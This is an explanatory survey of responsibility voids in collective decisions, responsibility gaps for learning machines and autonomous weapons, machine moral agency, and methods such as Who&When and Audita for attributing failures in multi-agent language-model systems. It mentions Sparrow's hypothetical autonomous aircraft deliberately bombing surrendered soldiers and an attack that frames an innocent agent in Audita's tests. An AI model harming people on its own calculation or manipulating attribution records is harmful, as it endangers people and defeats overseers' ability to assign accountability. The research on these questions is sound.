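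Duijf argues that competition never produces voids. If each of the fishermen was justified in thinking only of himself, they were not acting as a group, so there is no group responsibility to pass on to anyone, and the loss of the fish is a tragedy but not a void. If they should have been cooperating, those who thought only of themselves are to blame. This conclusion depends on the narrower definition, since someone who defines voids without mentioning group responsibility could still call the tragedy a void.

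Cooperation can produce responsibility voids even when everyone reasons well. Suppose two footballers, Clarice and Devin, are attacking together, and Clarice has to pass left or right at the same moment as Devin chooses which way to run. Either side would work equally well if they both chose it. She passes left because she expects him to go left, he runs right because he expects her to pass right, and their team loses. Each can accuse the other of guessing wrong, but neither guess was worse than the other.

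An agreement beforehand would have prevented this void. So would an established habit of going right, because a player who ignored it would be at fault. Members can also disagree about facts outside the group. Suppose Ann and Bob must vote unanimously to give a good researcher tenure, but Bob wrongly thinks the researcher's work is poor. Bob is the obvious person to blame, unless he had good grounds for his opinion.

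Duijf therefore disagrees with Braham and van Hees more about how to look for responsibility voids than about the committee. He thinks one should ask whether the members were supposed to be working together and whether their false beliefs were justified. He suggests that experts' beliefs are usually justified, which would make voids more likely in expert committees than in lay ones.

### Which procedures avoid voids

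Duijf and Van De Putte study committees like Pettit's mathematically. They allow insincere votes and assume that members know the procedure but nothing about how the others will vote. Each committee has at least three members, and no question requires unanimity. A member is responsible for a decision if she could have cast another ballot that would avoid the decision in every case where hers would, and in some cases where hers would not.

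Pettit's committee has no responsibility voids when it decides in favour of the pay cut. A member's best way to avoid that decision is to vote no on every question, and if all the members did so, the committee would reject the pay cut. But suppose three experts are advising a government on a farm policy. They vote on whether it would create inequality among farmers, whether it would produce a food surplus, and whether society needs a surplus. The government should adopt the policy if it would create no inequality and the answers to the other two questions match. All three experts answer no, yes and no, so the committee rejects the policy.

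Suppose the rejection was a mistake. An expert could have voted that there would be no surplus. That would have favoured adoption if the committee decided that a surplus was not needed, but counted against it if the committee decided that one was. Since she did not know how the others would vote, no other choice was a better way to avoid rejection. The same is true of her colleagues, so none of them is responsible.

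Duijf and Van De Putte prove that a procedure has a responsibility void for a given decision exactly when at least one of the ballots that are best for avoiding the decision would produce it if everyone cast that ballot. Voids therefore cannot occur if each question always counts in the same direction. The farm case doesn't meet this condition, because a surplus counts for or against the policy depending on whether society needs one. An ordinary hiring rule can also fail to meet it. If a committee invites candidates who meet every criterion, rejects those who meet none and discusses the rest, nobody is ever responsible for the decision to discuss someone.

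Avoiding responsibility voids may require accepting what Braham and van Hees call fragmentation, where members of a group are responsible for different features of one outcome. In their example, a hiring committee has three candidates, Ben, Alice and Charlie. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, and the chairman breaks it by voting for Ben. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist, but not for the appointment of a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie.

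Braham and van Hees prove that if a procedure never produces voids or fragmentation, one person must be a dictator who can force any outcome. The proof uses their own conditions of responsibility and assumes that there are at least three possible outcomes and that every alternative is reasonable. It also treats any way of grouping the outcomes as a morally relevant feature, including whether the new colleague is bald. They reply that the proof does not need all of these features, but they do not work out which ones it needs. For a procedure without a dictator, the theorem shows only that some combination of choices leads to a void or to fragmentation, and that combination might be unlikely. Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than voids or dictators.

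*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* reaches a harsher result. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) concerns procedures with perfect information, in which agents act in turn and see what the others have done. Such a procedure has no voids if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", in which the agents choose one of their number to decide alone. (The paper calls voids "responsibility gaps", a term that other writers use for harm done by machines.)

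If people are responsible for an outcome only when they had a strategy that would have prevented it, ordinary voting can leave no one responsible. Suppose three people vote aloud, one after another, and all vote yes, so a bill passes by majority. The first voter could not have guaranteed its defeat. Neither could the second, because the third might still have voted yes. By the third person's turn, the bill already had a majority. If the first person had instead picked one of the others to decide alone, and that person had passed the bill, they would be responsible because they could have rejected it.

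*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) considers three factories that each choose a lake in which to dump a pollutant. Having them choose at the same time, without knowing one another's choices, is probably the worst procedure for enforcing individual responsibility. If they choose in turn, the last factory is sometimes the only one responsible, but some sequences of choices still leave no factory individually responsible.

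A designer might also want to avoid the opposite problem, in which so many people share responsibility that it is unclear who must answer for the outcome. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that two agents can avoid this only if one of them is a dictator. With more than two agents, every procedure that avoids it is an elected dictatorship.

These results seem less alarming given how strict their test of responsibility is. In a simultaneous majority vote among three people, nobody can guarantee the result, so nobody is ever responsible under a test that requires that power. Under Braham and van Hees's conditions, the people who voted for a harmful bill would usually be responsible, since they could have voted against it. A legislature therefore doesn't need to give one member sole power over its decisions just because its members fail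 the stricter test.

If the operator of the unmanned aircraft must either pick the crash site or permanently hand the choice to the software, the case already resembles an elected dictatorship. Some agent could then always have chosen differently, but that agent may be the software, and the power to choose does not show that software can be responsible.

### Holding the group responsible

Several different ideas go by the name of collective responsibility, and writers do not use the labels consistently. It is useful to separate three:

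- Collective responsibility, in the strict sense, belongs to the group itself, as when a company is responsible for a leak.
- Shared responsibility belongs to each of several individuals for the same outcome, as with two assassins who shoot simultaneously.
- Joint responsibility belongs to individuals together for something that none of them could have done or prevented alone.

*What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* discusses the example of a man trapped under a collapsed building. The people nearby could free him only by coordinating to remove the beams. Some philosophers hold these people collectively responsible if they let him die, even though they are strangers and belong to no organisation.

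In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Pettit defend collective responsibility in the strict sense. They argue that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgements about its options, and can control what it does. Pettit's committee has a procedure for forming judgements, and its judgement about the pay cut differs from every member's. The firm can act on that judgement. List and Pettit think that if nobody could hold such groups responsible, people could arrange to profit from harmful decisions that nobody had to answer for.

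Individualists object that holding a company responsible gives its members an excuse, since they can blame the company and carry on as before. They also doubt that a group must be responsible whenever no individual is. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* rejects the assumption that the total amount of moral responsibility must always stay the same. A group that creates an atmosphere of lawlessness may make it harder for its members to behave well, and so reduce their responsibility, without becoming responsible itself.

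Defenders of group responsibility can reply that it adds to the members' responsibility rather than replacing it. The spouses could blame the firm for the pay cut, A and C for a careless judgement about the device, and whoever wrote the voting rules for failing to foresee what the rules could lead to. Braham and van Hees similarly point out that a person may not be responsible for a committee's decision if we consider only the vote, but may be responsible if we also consider how the committee came to exist. Blaming the firm also gives its members a reason to change the procedure, which blaming A and C for one mistake might not.

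The reply works best when the members have some power over the rules. If they do not, a fine on the firm may mostly hurt workers who had no say in the decision. The reply also does not help with the trapped man, because the people around him have no procedure for forming a judgement and no firm to blame. If they are responsible, they must be responsible as individuals, perhaps for failing to organise when they could have.

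## Whether an artificial agent can be responsible

If the unmanned aircraft's software picked the village, one candidate for responsibility is a machine. Some philosophers think that in cases like this neither the machine nor any person is responsible, and they call this a responsibility gap.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that people often have too little control over machines that learn to be responsible for what they do. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that the machine cannot take their place. Together they give this argument:

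1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine can neither control nor foresee what it will do.
3. The machine cannot bear responsibility either.
4. So nobody is responsible for the harm it does.

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. The manufacturer passes control to the operator by supplying a manual that describes what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down her house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

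No manual can describe exactly what a learning machine will do. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. It makes an executive miss an important meeting by leaving him waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but could not have predicted this wait, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. A system has to make errors to learn by trial and error, so the wait was not an ordinary defect.

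Matthias points out that having an expert check every decision often defeats the purpose of using a program to make them. He describes a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. If a pathologist were available to check the results, nobody would need the program.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less they could predict or control what it does. The commander who sent it did not choose the target, and nobody can punish the aircraft. But Sparrow argues that someone must be able to answer for deaths in war, or we treat our enemies like vermin. He concludes that using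 such weapons is unethical.

### Control over a learning machine

A machine's unpredictability does not by itself excuse the person who uses it. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, imagines someone who chooses to use dangerous equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm. She knows that she cannot predict or control it, but she can still be responsible for the harm it does.

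Matthias anticipated a similar objection, that a manufacturer may know that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance. He replies that this does not guarantee against errors and so does not help to assign responsibility. This inference seems hasty, because the knowledge condition requires only a foreseeable risk. The manufacturer could foresee that the lift would sometimes strand a passenger, even without knowing which one. Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising the dangers.

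Matthias's argument is strongest when the risk is small, buyers know about it and no safer machine would do the job. But an accident under those conditions resembles another of his examples, in which a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control and it falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and the long signal delay. That example involves no learning, and Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. Learning machines may therefore make a familiar kind of accident more common without creating a new kind. He could reply that this is bad enough, because harm without fault would become routine as machines took over diagnosis and traffic control.

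Nyholm also denies that most machines act independently. An automated car pursues goals and follows rules, but people start it, supervise it and can update its software. He calls this supervised agency and distinguishes it from "responsible" agency, which includes the ability to understand criticism and to defend or change what one does. In his view, the car and its supervisors act together with the people in charge, so we should ask which of those people are most responsible. Kropp and Renner, in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility*, similarly hold that a robot can act only with the people who deploy and maintain it.

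Collaborators usually share an aim that each of them understands, so a car may be merely an instrument rather than a collaborator. Its user would then be responsible for it in the ordinary way, which would not reopen the responsibility gap. A more serious problem is that people who nominally supervise a machine may be unable to do so in practice. Sparrow expected air combat to become too fast for people to approve each attack, and enemies to disrupt the communications they would need. Even a pilot who fires the missile herself may rely on software that labels other aircraft as friends or enemies.

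Himmelreich (2019) argues that military commanders have control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and suggests that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. This is plausible if control includes the decision to deploy. A commander who could have kept the aircraft on the ground had a strategy that would have saved the surrendering soldiers.

Sparrow would object that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. He compares programmers to parents, who are not responsible for their children's actions once the children have left their care. But this principle looks false, because a gang leader who orders his followers to shoot someone is responsible for the death even though they choose to obey.

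His other comparison, with child soldiers, may support the opposite conclusion. Child soldiers have enough autonomy that their commander does not fully control them, but not enough to be responsible for their actions. Yet most people would hold the commander responsible for the civilians they killed, partly because he armed people who could not be responsible themselves.

A narrower gap remains when careful tests have given a commander every reason to trust a weapon, but it then commits an atrocity of a kind nobody had reason to expect. He is responsible for deploying it, but it would be harsh to treat him as a war criminal.

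### Accepting responsibility or doing without it

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war. They propose "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do.

Someone who volunteers to take responsibility for harm done by a machine can take on duties to explain, apologise and compensate, but it is less clear that she can make herself deserve blame. If an innocent woman offers to serve a murderer's sentence, a court that agrees will punish the wrong person. In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?*, Maximilian Kiener (2022) argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm that a machine has done or will do, much as they can give permission simply by consenting. He rejects the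 idea that a commander can accept liability to blame and punishment in advance.

Companies do not always volunteer to answer for their machines. Nyholm describes two crashes in 2016. Google admitted it bore "some responsibility" after one of its self-driving cars hit a bus in California. But Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible" after a Tesla in autopilot mode hit a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man inside the car. If answerability depended only on such statements, the people best placed to prevent harm could decline it. A law could avoid this by requiring somebody to accept answerability before a machine goes into use.

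Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that new technologies create a responsibility gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can extend to them. Someone who believes in the gap can reply that a flexible practice may still be unjust, as when European courts put pigs on trial even though the pigs were not responsible.

John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. When moral considerations conflict and nobody can satisfy them all, the person who decides carries a heavy burden. People sometimes cope by delegating the choice to someone else, who then carries the burden. Delegating the choice to a machine could spare everyone that burden. For example, a hospital might let software decide which of two patients gets the last ventilator.

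Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues the opposite about war. Citing the political theorist Michael Walzer, Filler holds that people may use violence to prevent a greater evil but remain responsible for the wrong they do, and that the use of machines must not lessen this responsibility. A commander who refuses to use AI can also have dirty hands if using it could reasonably have reduced harm to civilians.

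Delegation probably removes less responsibility than Danaher hopes. If the hospital's software favours the younger patient, someone chose that rule or bought the software without asking about its rules, so the hospital may have made the tragic choice in advance. Some victims would also object to people being relieved of responsibility. Nyholm reports that Danaher had earlier described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm done by a robot but nobody is a fitting target.

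### What a bearer of responsibility needs

Sparrow rules out holding the machine responsible because he thinks responsibility requires the capacity to be punished. An army could dock a robot's wages, restrain it or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered. The suffering would also have to matter to people. It would have to satisfy a victim's relatives, and if the robot turned out to be innocent, we would have to feel that we had wronged it. He adds that even a machine with superhuman skill on the battlefield might not meet these conditions, so greater capability alone does not refute his argument. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls Sparrow's worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to military robots.

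But a person can be responsible when punishment is impossible. A bomber who dies in his own explosion will never suffer for it, yet he is responsible for the other deaths. Sparrow could reply that the bomber was at least the kind of being that can suffer. Sparrow would then need to explain why the capacity to suffer is necessary for responsibility, and not just for punishment.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, define moral agency without referring to minds. A system is an agent if it interacts with its environment, can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and can adapt the rules by which it changes. It is a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or harm. Their disagreement with Sparrow is limited, because they separate accountability from responsibility. A machine can be accountable as the source of a harm, and people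 may have to modify or disconnect it, even if it is not responsible.

Many philosophers require more than this and think that a machine cannot be responsible unless it is conscious. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, challenges this. The dispute concerns phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experiences such as pain. It does not concern access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning and memory. Semler accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, but argues that four other capacities could exist without any feeling:

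- Intentional action requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything.
- Possessing moral concepts means being able to use them well. A system could know that pain is bad and that people want it to stop, and lack only the knowledge of how it feels.
- Responsiveness to moral reasons means noticing what matters morally, treating it as a reason and deciding differently when the reasons change.
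- Moral understanding means being able to explain why an action is wrong and apply the explanation to new cases.

To test the result, Semler imagines a "philosophical zombie", a being that functions exactly like a human but feels nothing. The zombie has harmed someone, knows that it did wrong, can explain why, and offers compensation. Semler sees no reason why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible.

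The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that an agent needs some sense of pleasure and pain to be morally competent. Semler replies that moral understanding often goes beyond experience. For example, people understand that making an octopus suffer is wrong, although they cannot imagine what its suffering is like. The example is inconclusive because those people have all felt pain themselves. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. Theories that base responsibility on emotions such as guilt and resentment would also be hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent without consciousness can be responsible.

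Semler and Sparrow disagree about whether responsibility depends on how an agent can respond to praise and blame. Semler says that if the purpose of praise is to make someone happy, praising a zombie would be out of place, but the zombie could still be praiseworthy. Sparrow ties blame to the possibility of punishment, so he cannot accept that an agent could be blameworthy when blaming it would be out of place.

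Companies are a useful comparison because many people already hold them responsible, although a company feels nothing. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List (2021) tentatively argues that AI systems might also qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. He recommends that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or someone has agreed to accept liability. But the analogy is incomplete. Semler notes that a company has conscious members, and a defender of the consciousness requirement could say that the company's agency depends on them. A fine also affects a company's owners and managers, who can change how it behaves, whereas a machine has no members and has no money unless the law lets it own some.

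*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that arguments like Sparrow's rely on an incoherent idea, a weapon that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. If the weapon really decides, it is responsible, and if it does not, its "decisions" are really those of the people who built and deployed it. Young children are a problem for this dilemma, since a four-year-old makes real decisions but few people would hold her fully responsible for them.

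None of these arguments shows that current machines are responsible. Semler thinks genuine artificial moral agents are still a long way off and excludes simple chatbots. Keshet's account excludes current language models too.

### Control as the correct running of a program

Beckers avoids most of this dispute by setting a weak condition for control. He treats any action that results from the correct operation of an AI system's program as under the system's control. Whether the system is responsible then depends on his causal and knowledge conditions.

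This lets him apply his definition to existing systems without first deciding whether they have free will. A system could also apply the definition to itself, for example to avoid actions that would make it responsible for harm.

The drawback is that his control condition ignores where the program came from. Suppose a designer writes aircraft software that always prefers to crash on villages. The program runs correctly, so the software counts as having control, but it seems more like Kurt, who was brainwashed into stealing a lunch, than like an ordinary thief. The condition also needs a standard of correctness. The lift that stranded the executive was running correctly, because it has to make errors to learn. A program with a bug does what its code specifies but not what its designer intended, and it is unclear which of these counts as correct.

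These problems matter less because Beckers does not treat responsibility as enough for blame. He also sets aside role responsibility, which the aircraft's operator has. His definition could therefore make the software responsible for the villagers' deaths without excusing the operator. The manufacturer would be wrong to cite the software's responsibility as proof that no person has to answer for the deaths.

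### The moral proxy problem

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, assumes that machines cannot yet bear responsibility and treats them as moral proxies, which make decisions on behalf of people. The moral proxy problem is to determine whom a machine acts for. An automated car might act for its user, who would otherwise be driving, or for the designer or regulator who controls how thousands of cars behave. Whom a machine acts for can change what it ought to do when it faces a risk.

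In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected number of survivors there is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so a risk-neutral system, which considers only this average, will always choose the second accident. Thoma thinks many people would choose the first, to be sure of saving someone, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

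Suppose a designer has to settle 100 such choices at once, all in the same way, and that the results are independent.

| | Certain rescue | Gamble | Chance that the gamble saves fewer people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice | 1 saved | 1.5 saved on average | 50% |
| 100 choices | 100 saved | 150 saved on average | less than 0.5% |

If the designer chose the cautious policy, more people would almost certainly die. Thoma gives a similar example with cars, in which staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might stay in lane to avoid any risk of killing two people. But over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane would kill 300 people on average, while changing lanes would kill an average of 200.

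The number of choices a designer needs depends on the odds. Thoma also mentions a rescue with only a 34% chance of saving three people, which saves 1.02 on average. Over 100 choices, that gamble still has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the certain rescue. Reducing this to 1% would take roughly 27,000 choices. The results also have to be independent. If every rescue centre runs the same software and it overestimates the odds, the errors will not cancel out, however often the gamble is repeated.

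Thoma finds problems with both solutions. If machines act for their users, designers have to ignore deaths they can predict. If machines act for designers, companies or governments take over decisions about which reasonable people disagree, and users may have to watch the results of choices they would never have made.

She thinks this also makes it harder for designers and users to share responsibility. It seems unfair to hold designers responsible for extra deaths that result from respecting users' caution, or to hold a user responsible for a gamble she would have rejected. The unfairness may be smaller if the designer and user are responsible for different features of the outcome, as in Braham and van Hees's hiring committee. The designer could be responsible for the policy and its total death toll, and the user for relying on the system on a particular occasion.

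### How people blame machines

In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015) compared judgements about humans and robots in a version of the trolley case. A train is about to kill four miners, and either a repairman or a repair robot can divert it to a track where it will kill one. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the man to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. They blamed the man more for diverting the train than for doing nothing.

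Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked participants to assign blame when a car controlled by both a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. If only one of the two drivers had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues worry that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automated cars.

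That worry makes sense only if public opinion can be wrong. If participants' answers determined who deserved blame, juries that shared their opinions could not be too lenient. The wording of such experiments can also obscure the main philosophical question, which is whether a robot can deserve blame at all. A participant asked to rate a robot's blame may choose a high number to express that the robot did something bad, without believing that it can.

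The experiments are better evidence of what people expect from robots than of whether robots can be responsible. If Malle's participants thought that robots should minimise deaths, this could explain why they blamed a robot more than a man for not acting. It would not show that the expectation was justified, or that the robot rather than its designer had failed to meet it.

Some researchers nevertheless propose using survey answers to decide how machines should act in dilemmas. Thoma points out that this approach treats the machine as a proxy for an individual user, because participants judge one situation at a time. Someone who prefers the certain rescue when she imagines a single emergency might choose the gamble if she were setting a policy for a hundred emergencies.

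## Finding causes in the records of multi-agent systems

The causal tests described earlier start from existing equations, which investigators of a real accident don't have. To test whether the unmanned aircraft's software caused the crash on the village, they would need a model of how each part of the system would have behaved in other circumstances, a record of what each agent did and knew, and a way to replay the flight with one action changed.

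Investigators can sometimes look for causes by running a large neural network, since nobody can write readable equations for one. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) study a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles. To explain a crash, they remove obstacles, rerun the simulation and look for a minimal set of obstacles that is enough to produce the same kind of crash. The method takes many runs and relies on the assumption that the same track always produces the same drive, which would not hold on a real road.

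Records are often poor. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, point out that developers keep logs of AI agents for debugging. Nobody can tell from such a log alone whether it is complete, whether its entries are in the right order, or who wrote them. It is even harder to establish what an agent knew, because investigators have to infer this from the messages the agent received and any reasoning it wrote down.

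An exact replay requires the same model, software and environment. Many companies run their models on remote servers, where the same input can produce different outputs. Even on their own machines, Du and Chen had to run replays one at a time, because processing several together changes how the computer rounds numbers.

### Why exact answers take so long

Even with a perfect model, finding causes can take too long. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, an investigator must find facts to hold fixed so that changing the candidate cause prevents the outcome, and must then show that no smaller part of the candidate meets the same condition. Checking a proposed set of facts is quick, but finding one may mean trying a huge number of combinations, since 40 yes-or-no facts have about a trillion subsets. Ruling out every smaller cause can be just as slow.

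Halpern proved that deciding whether something is a cause under this definition is D₁ᴾ-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems that combine a question whose "yes" answers are quick to verify (the class NP) with one whose "no" answers are quick to verify (co-NP). No known method solves all such problems quickly.

Deciding whether something is a cause is harder under the earlier versions of the definition. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern proved in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) that the 2005 version is D₂ᴾ-complete, one level up in the same hierarchy. They also report an earlier result by Eiter and Lukasiewicz that the 2001 version is Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general, but only NP-complete if every variable has two values. In all these results, checking one possibility means solving some equations, whereas for a team of language models it may mean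 running the whole team again.

### Which agent failed, and at which step

Most researchers who study failures in teams of language models avoid this search by looking for a single responsible agent. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called Who&When, built from 184 failed attempts by 127 systems to answer real-world questions. For each failure, the task is to name the responsible agent and the step at which it made the decisive error.

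Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if the team would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to be correct. If several errors are decisive, they choose the earliest. Read literally, this but-for test can select a harmless error. Suppose one agent misreads a price at step 2, another corrects it at step 5, and a third uses the wrong exchange rate at step 9. The team would succeed if step 2 and every later step were correct, so the error at step 2 counts as decisive and is chosen over the one at step 9 because it came first.

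In practice, three experts chose the labels by reading the logs, which took them 84 hours in total. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before the group discussed them.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the causes in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly halved the log, keeping the half it judged to contain the error. The table averages the results over two types of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

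| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

No single method was best at identifying both the agent and the step. Reading the whole log helped to identify the agent, but it found the correct step less often than guessing would. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the correct step. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not consistently better than GPT-4o.

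Du and Chen repeated the test in 2026 with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model. Depending on the method, it named the correct agent in 41% to 51% of cases and the correct step in 26% to 34%. Accuracy had improved a lot for steps but not for agents. Qwen2.5-72B is well behind the strongest current models, so the result does not show how well those would do. Other researchers have trained models on logs with inserted faults, or have replayed failures with one step changed.

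The labels allow only one culprit, and better models would not fix that. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the logs, an agent whose role was to check or coordinate the work stayed silent through the decisive error, and a different agent was labelled the culprit. Someone who thinks omissions can be causes would want to include the silent agent too.

### Agents that act in sequence

Investigators who change an early action and replay the rest have to decide what the later agents do. If those agents repeat their recorded actions, correcting a wrong figure at the start may achieve nothing, because they go on using the old one. If they act perfectly, as in Zhang and colleagues' definition, their own mistakes disappear. Investigators can find out what would really have happened only by letting each agent respond to what it would then have seen.

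Triantafyllou and Singla (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study this problem in a standard framework where agents act over many steps, each agent sees only part of the situation, and actions have uncertain results. They connect the framework to causal models, so that chance events can be treated as exogenous variables. A replay can then change one agent's action while keeping the same randomness for every agent.

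They argue that an agent's degree of responsibility should take account of how many actual causes the agent took part in and its ability to manipulate that degree. For example, suppose an agent sends the same harmful command twice, and either copy is enough to cause the harm. Preventing the harm would require changing both copies, so a formula that counts messages could reduce the agent's degree from 1 to 1/2. In their simulations, the choice of causal definition also affected how much responsibility agents received.

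A follow-up, *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023), uses a tree search to look for actual causes without trying every possibility. This saves time, but a search that stops early can miss causes and so get the degrees of responsibility wrong.

### Audita

Du and Chen designed a system, Audita, to supply the record, the model and the replay together for groups of machines, such as warehouse robots, that language models command. Each agent signs its messages, cites the messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. Audita stores the messages in a record that nobody can alter without detection. The operator also registers each agent's duties, so that a message an agent should have sent but did not counts as a variable.

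Suppose three robot arms receive separate commands to swing into a worker's path. A safety lock stops the third arm, but the other two hit the worker at the same moment, and either blow alone would have injured him. A supervisor should have sent a halt command, which would have stopped every arm, but did not.

Audita first traces the citations back from the injury and screens out messages whose effects never reached it, such as the command to the third arm. In the earlier example of the assassin who missed, the causal model needed an extra variable to show that his bullet did not hit. Audita instead gets this kind of information from the recorded effects, before the causal test begins.

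Next, Audita grades the remaining candidates with the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. Let A1 and A2 equal 1 if the first two commands were sent, N equal 1 if there was no halt, and I equal 1 if the worker is injured:

I = N ∧ (A1 ∨ A2)

Changing N alone prevents the injury, so the missing halt is a cause. Changing one command does not prevent it, but changing both does, so the two commands together are another cause. Each cause gets the grade

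1 / (number of events in the cause + number of facts held fixed)

No facts need to be held fixed in this case, so the missing halt gets a grade of 1 and the pair of commands gets 1/2. An agent's degree is the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its messages, so the supervisor's degree is 1 and each commander's is 1/2. As with Chockler and Halpern's degrees, the agents' degrees need not add up to 1.

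Finally, Audita replays the incident with each proposed cause changed and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount. This rules out false causes if the replay is exact, but if the models run on a company's servers and their outputs vary, repeated runs provide only statistical evidence.

Audita then reports separately whether each agent had a duty, whether it breached it, whether the breach contributed to the harm, and how bad the harm was. If the commanders followed their instructions, they helped cause the injury but are not culpable. Wright similarly separates causation from legal liability.

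Du and Chen prove that, in their examples, this method identifies the same causes as the NESS test. The proof assumes that adding an event to the model never prevents the harm. The loader case, in which C fires only if B does not, breaks that assumption, so Audita's tests do not help settle the dispute about that case.

### How well Audita works

Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of language models solving school maths problems, with some inserted faults, and on simulated robot accidents based on 42 public accident records. The table shows the average error, where the error is the total difference between the reported and correct degrees of responsibility.

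| Method | Maths team | Simulated accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Changing one message at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

A version of Audita that was not given the correct answers to the maths problems did slightly better, at 0.159. In another 300 simulated incidents, nobody was at fault. Audita blamed no one, while the language models always named a culprit, even though the instructions allowed "none" as an answer.

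Du and Chen calculated the correct degrees of responsibility using Chockler and Halpern's formula and the registered duties, and Audita uses the same formula and duties. Its perfect score therefore shows that it calculates its definition correctly, but not that the definition assigns responsibility well. Without the duties, Audita did worse on the simulated accidents than a language model reading the log. The results also depend heavily on the choice of duties. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of conduct, the verdict on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

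They also showed that an attacker can easily make an innocent agent a cause of harm by adopting a policy of issuing a harmful command only if that agent sends a message. The agent's ordinary message then passes the but-for test for the harm. In 600 such incidents, the innocent agent's degree of responsibility always rose to 1, but Audita never found it culpable, because it had breached no duty.

Exact calculation soon becomes too slow. The time roughly doubles with each additional candidate message:

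| Candidate messages | Seconds |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 15.0 |
| 14 | 62.1 |

Du and Chen put the practical limit at about eight candidates if the answer is needed within a second. Accident investigators can wait longer, but if the time keeps doubling with each added candidate, 20 candidates would take about an hour and 30 about 47 days. The screening step can keep the number small, but not if hundreds of agents contributed to the harm.

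Audita also cannot detect influence outside the recorded channel. Du and Chen have so far tested it only in simulations and on language models, not on physical robots.

### The attack on Hugging Face

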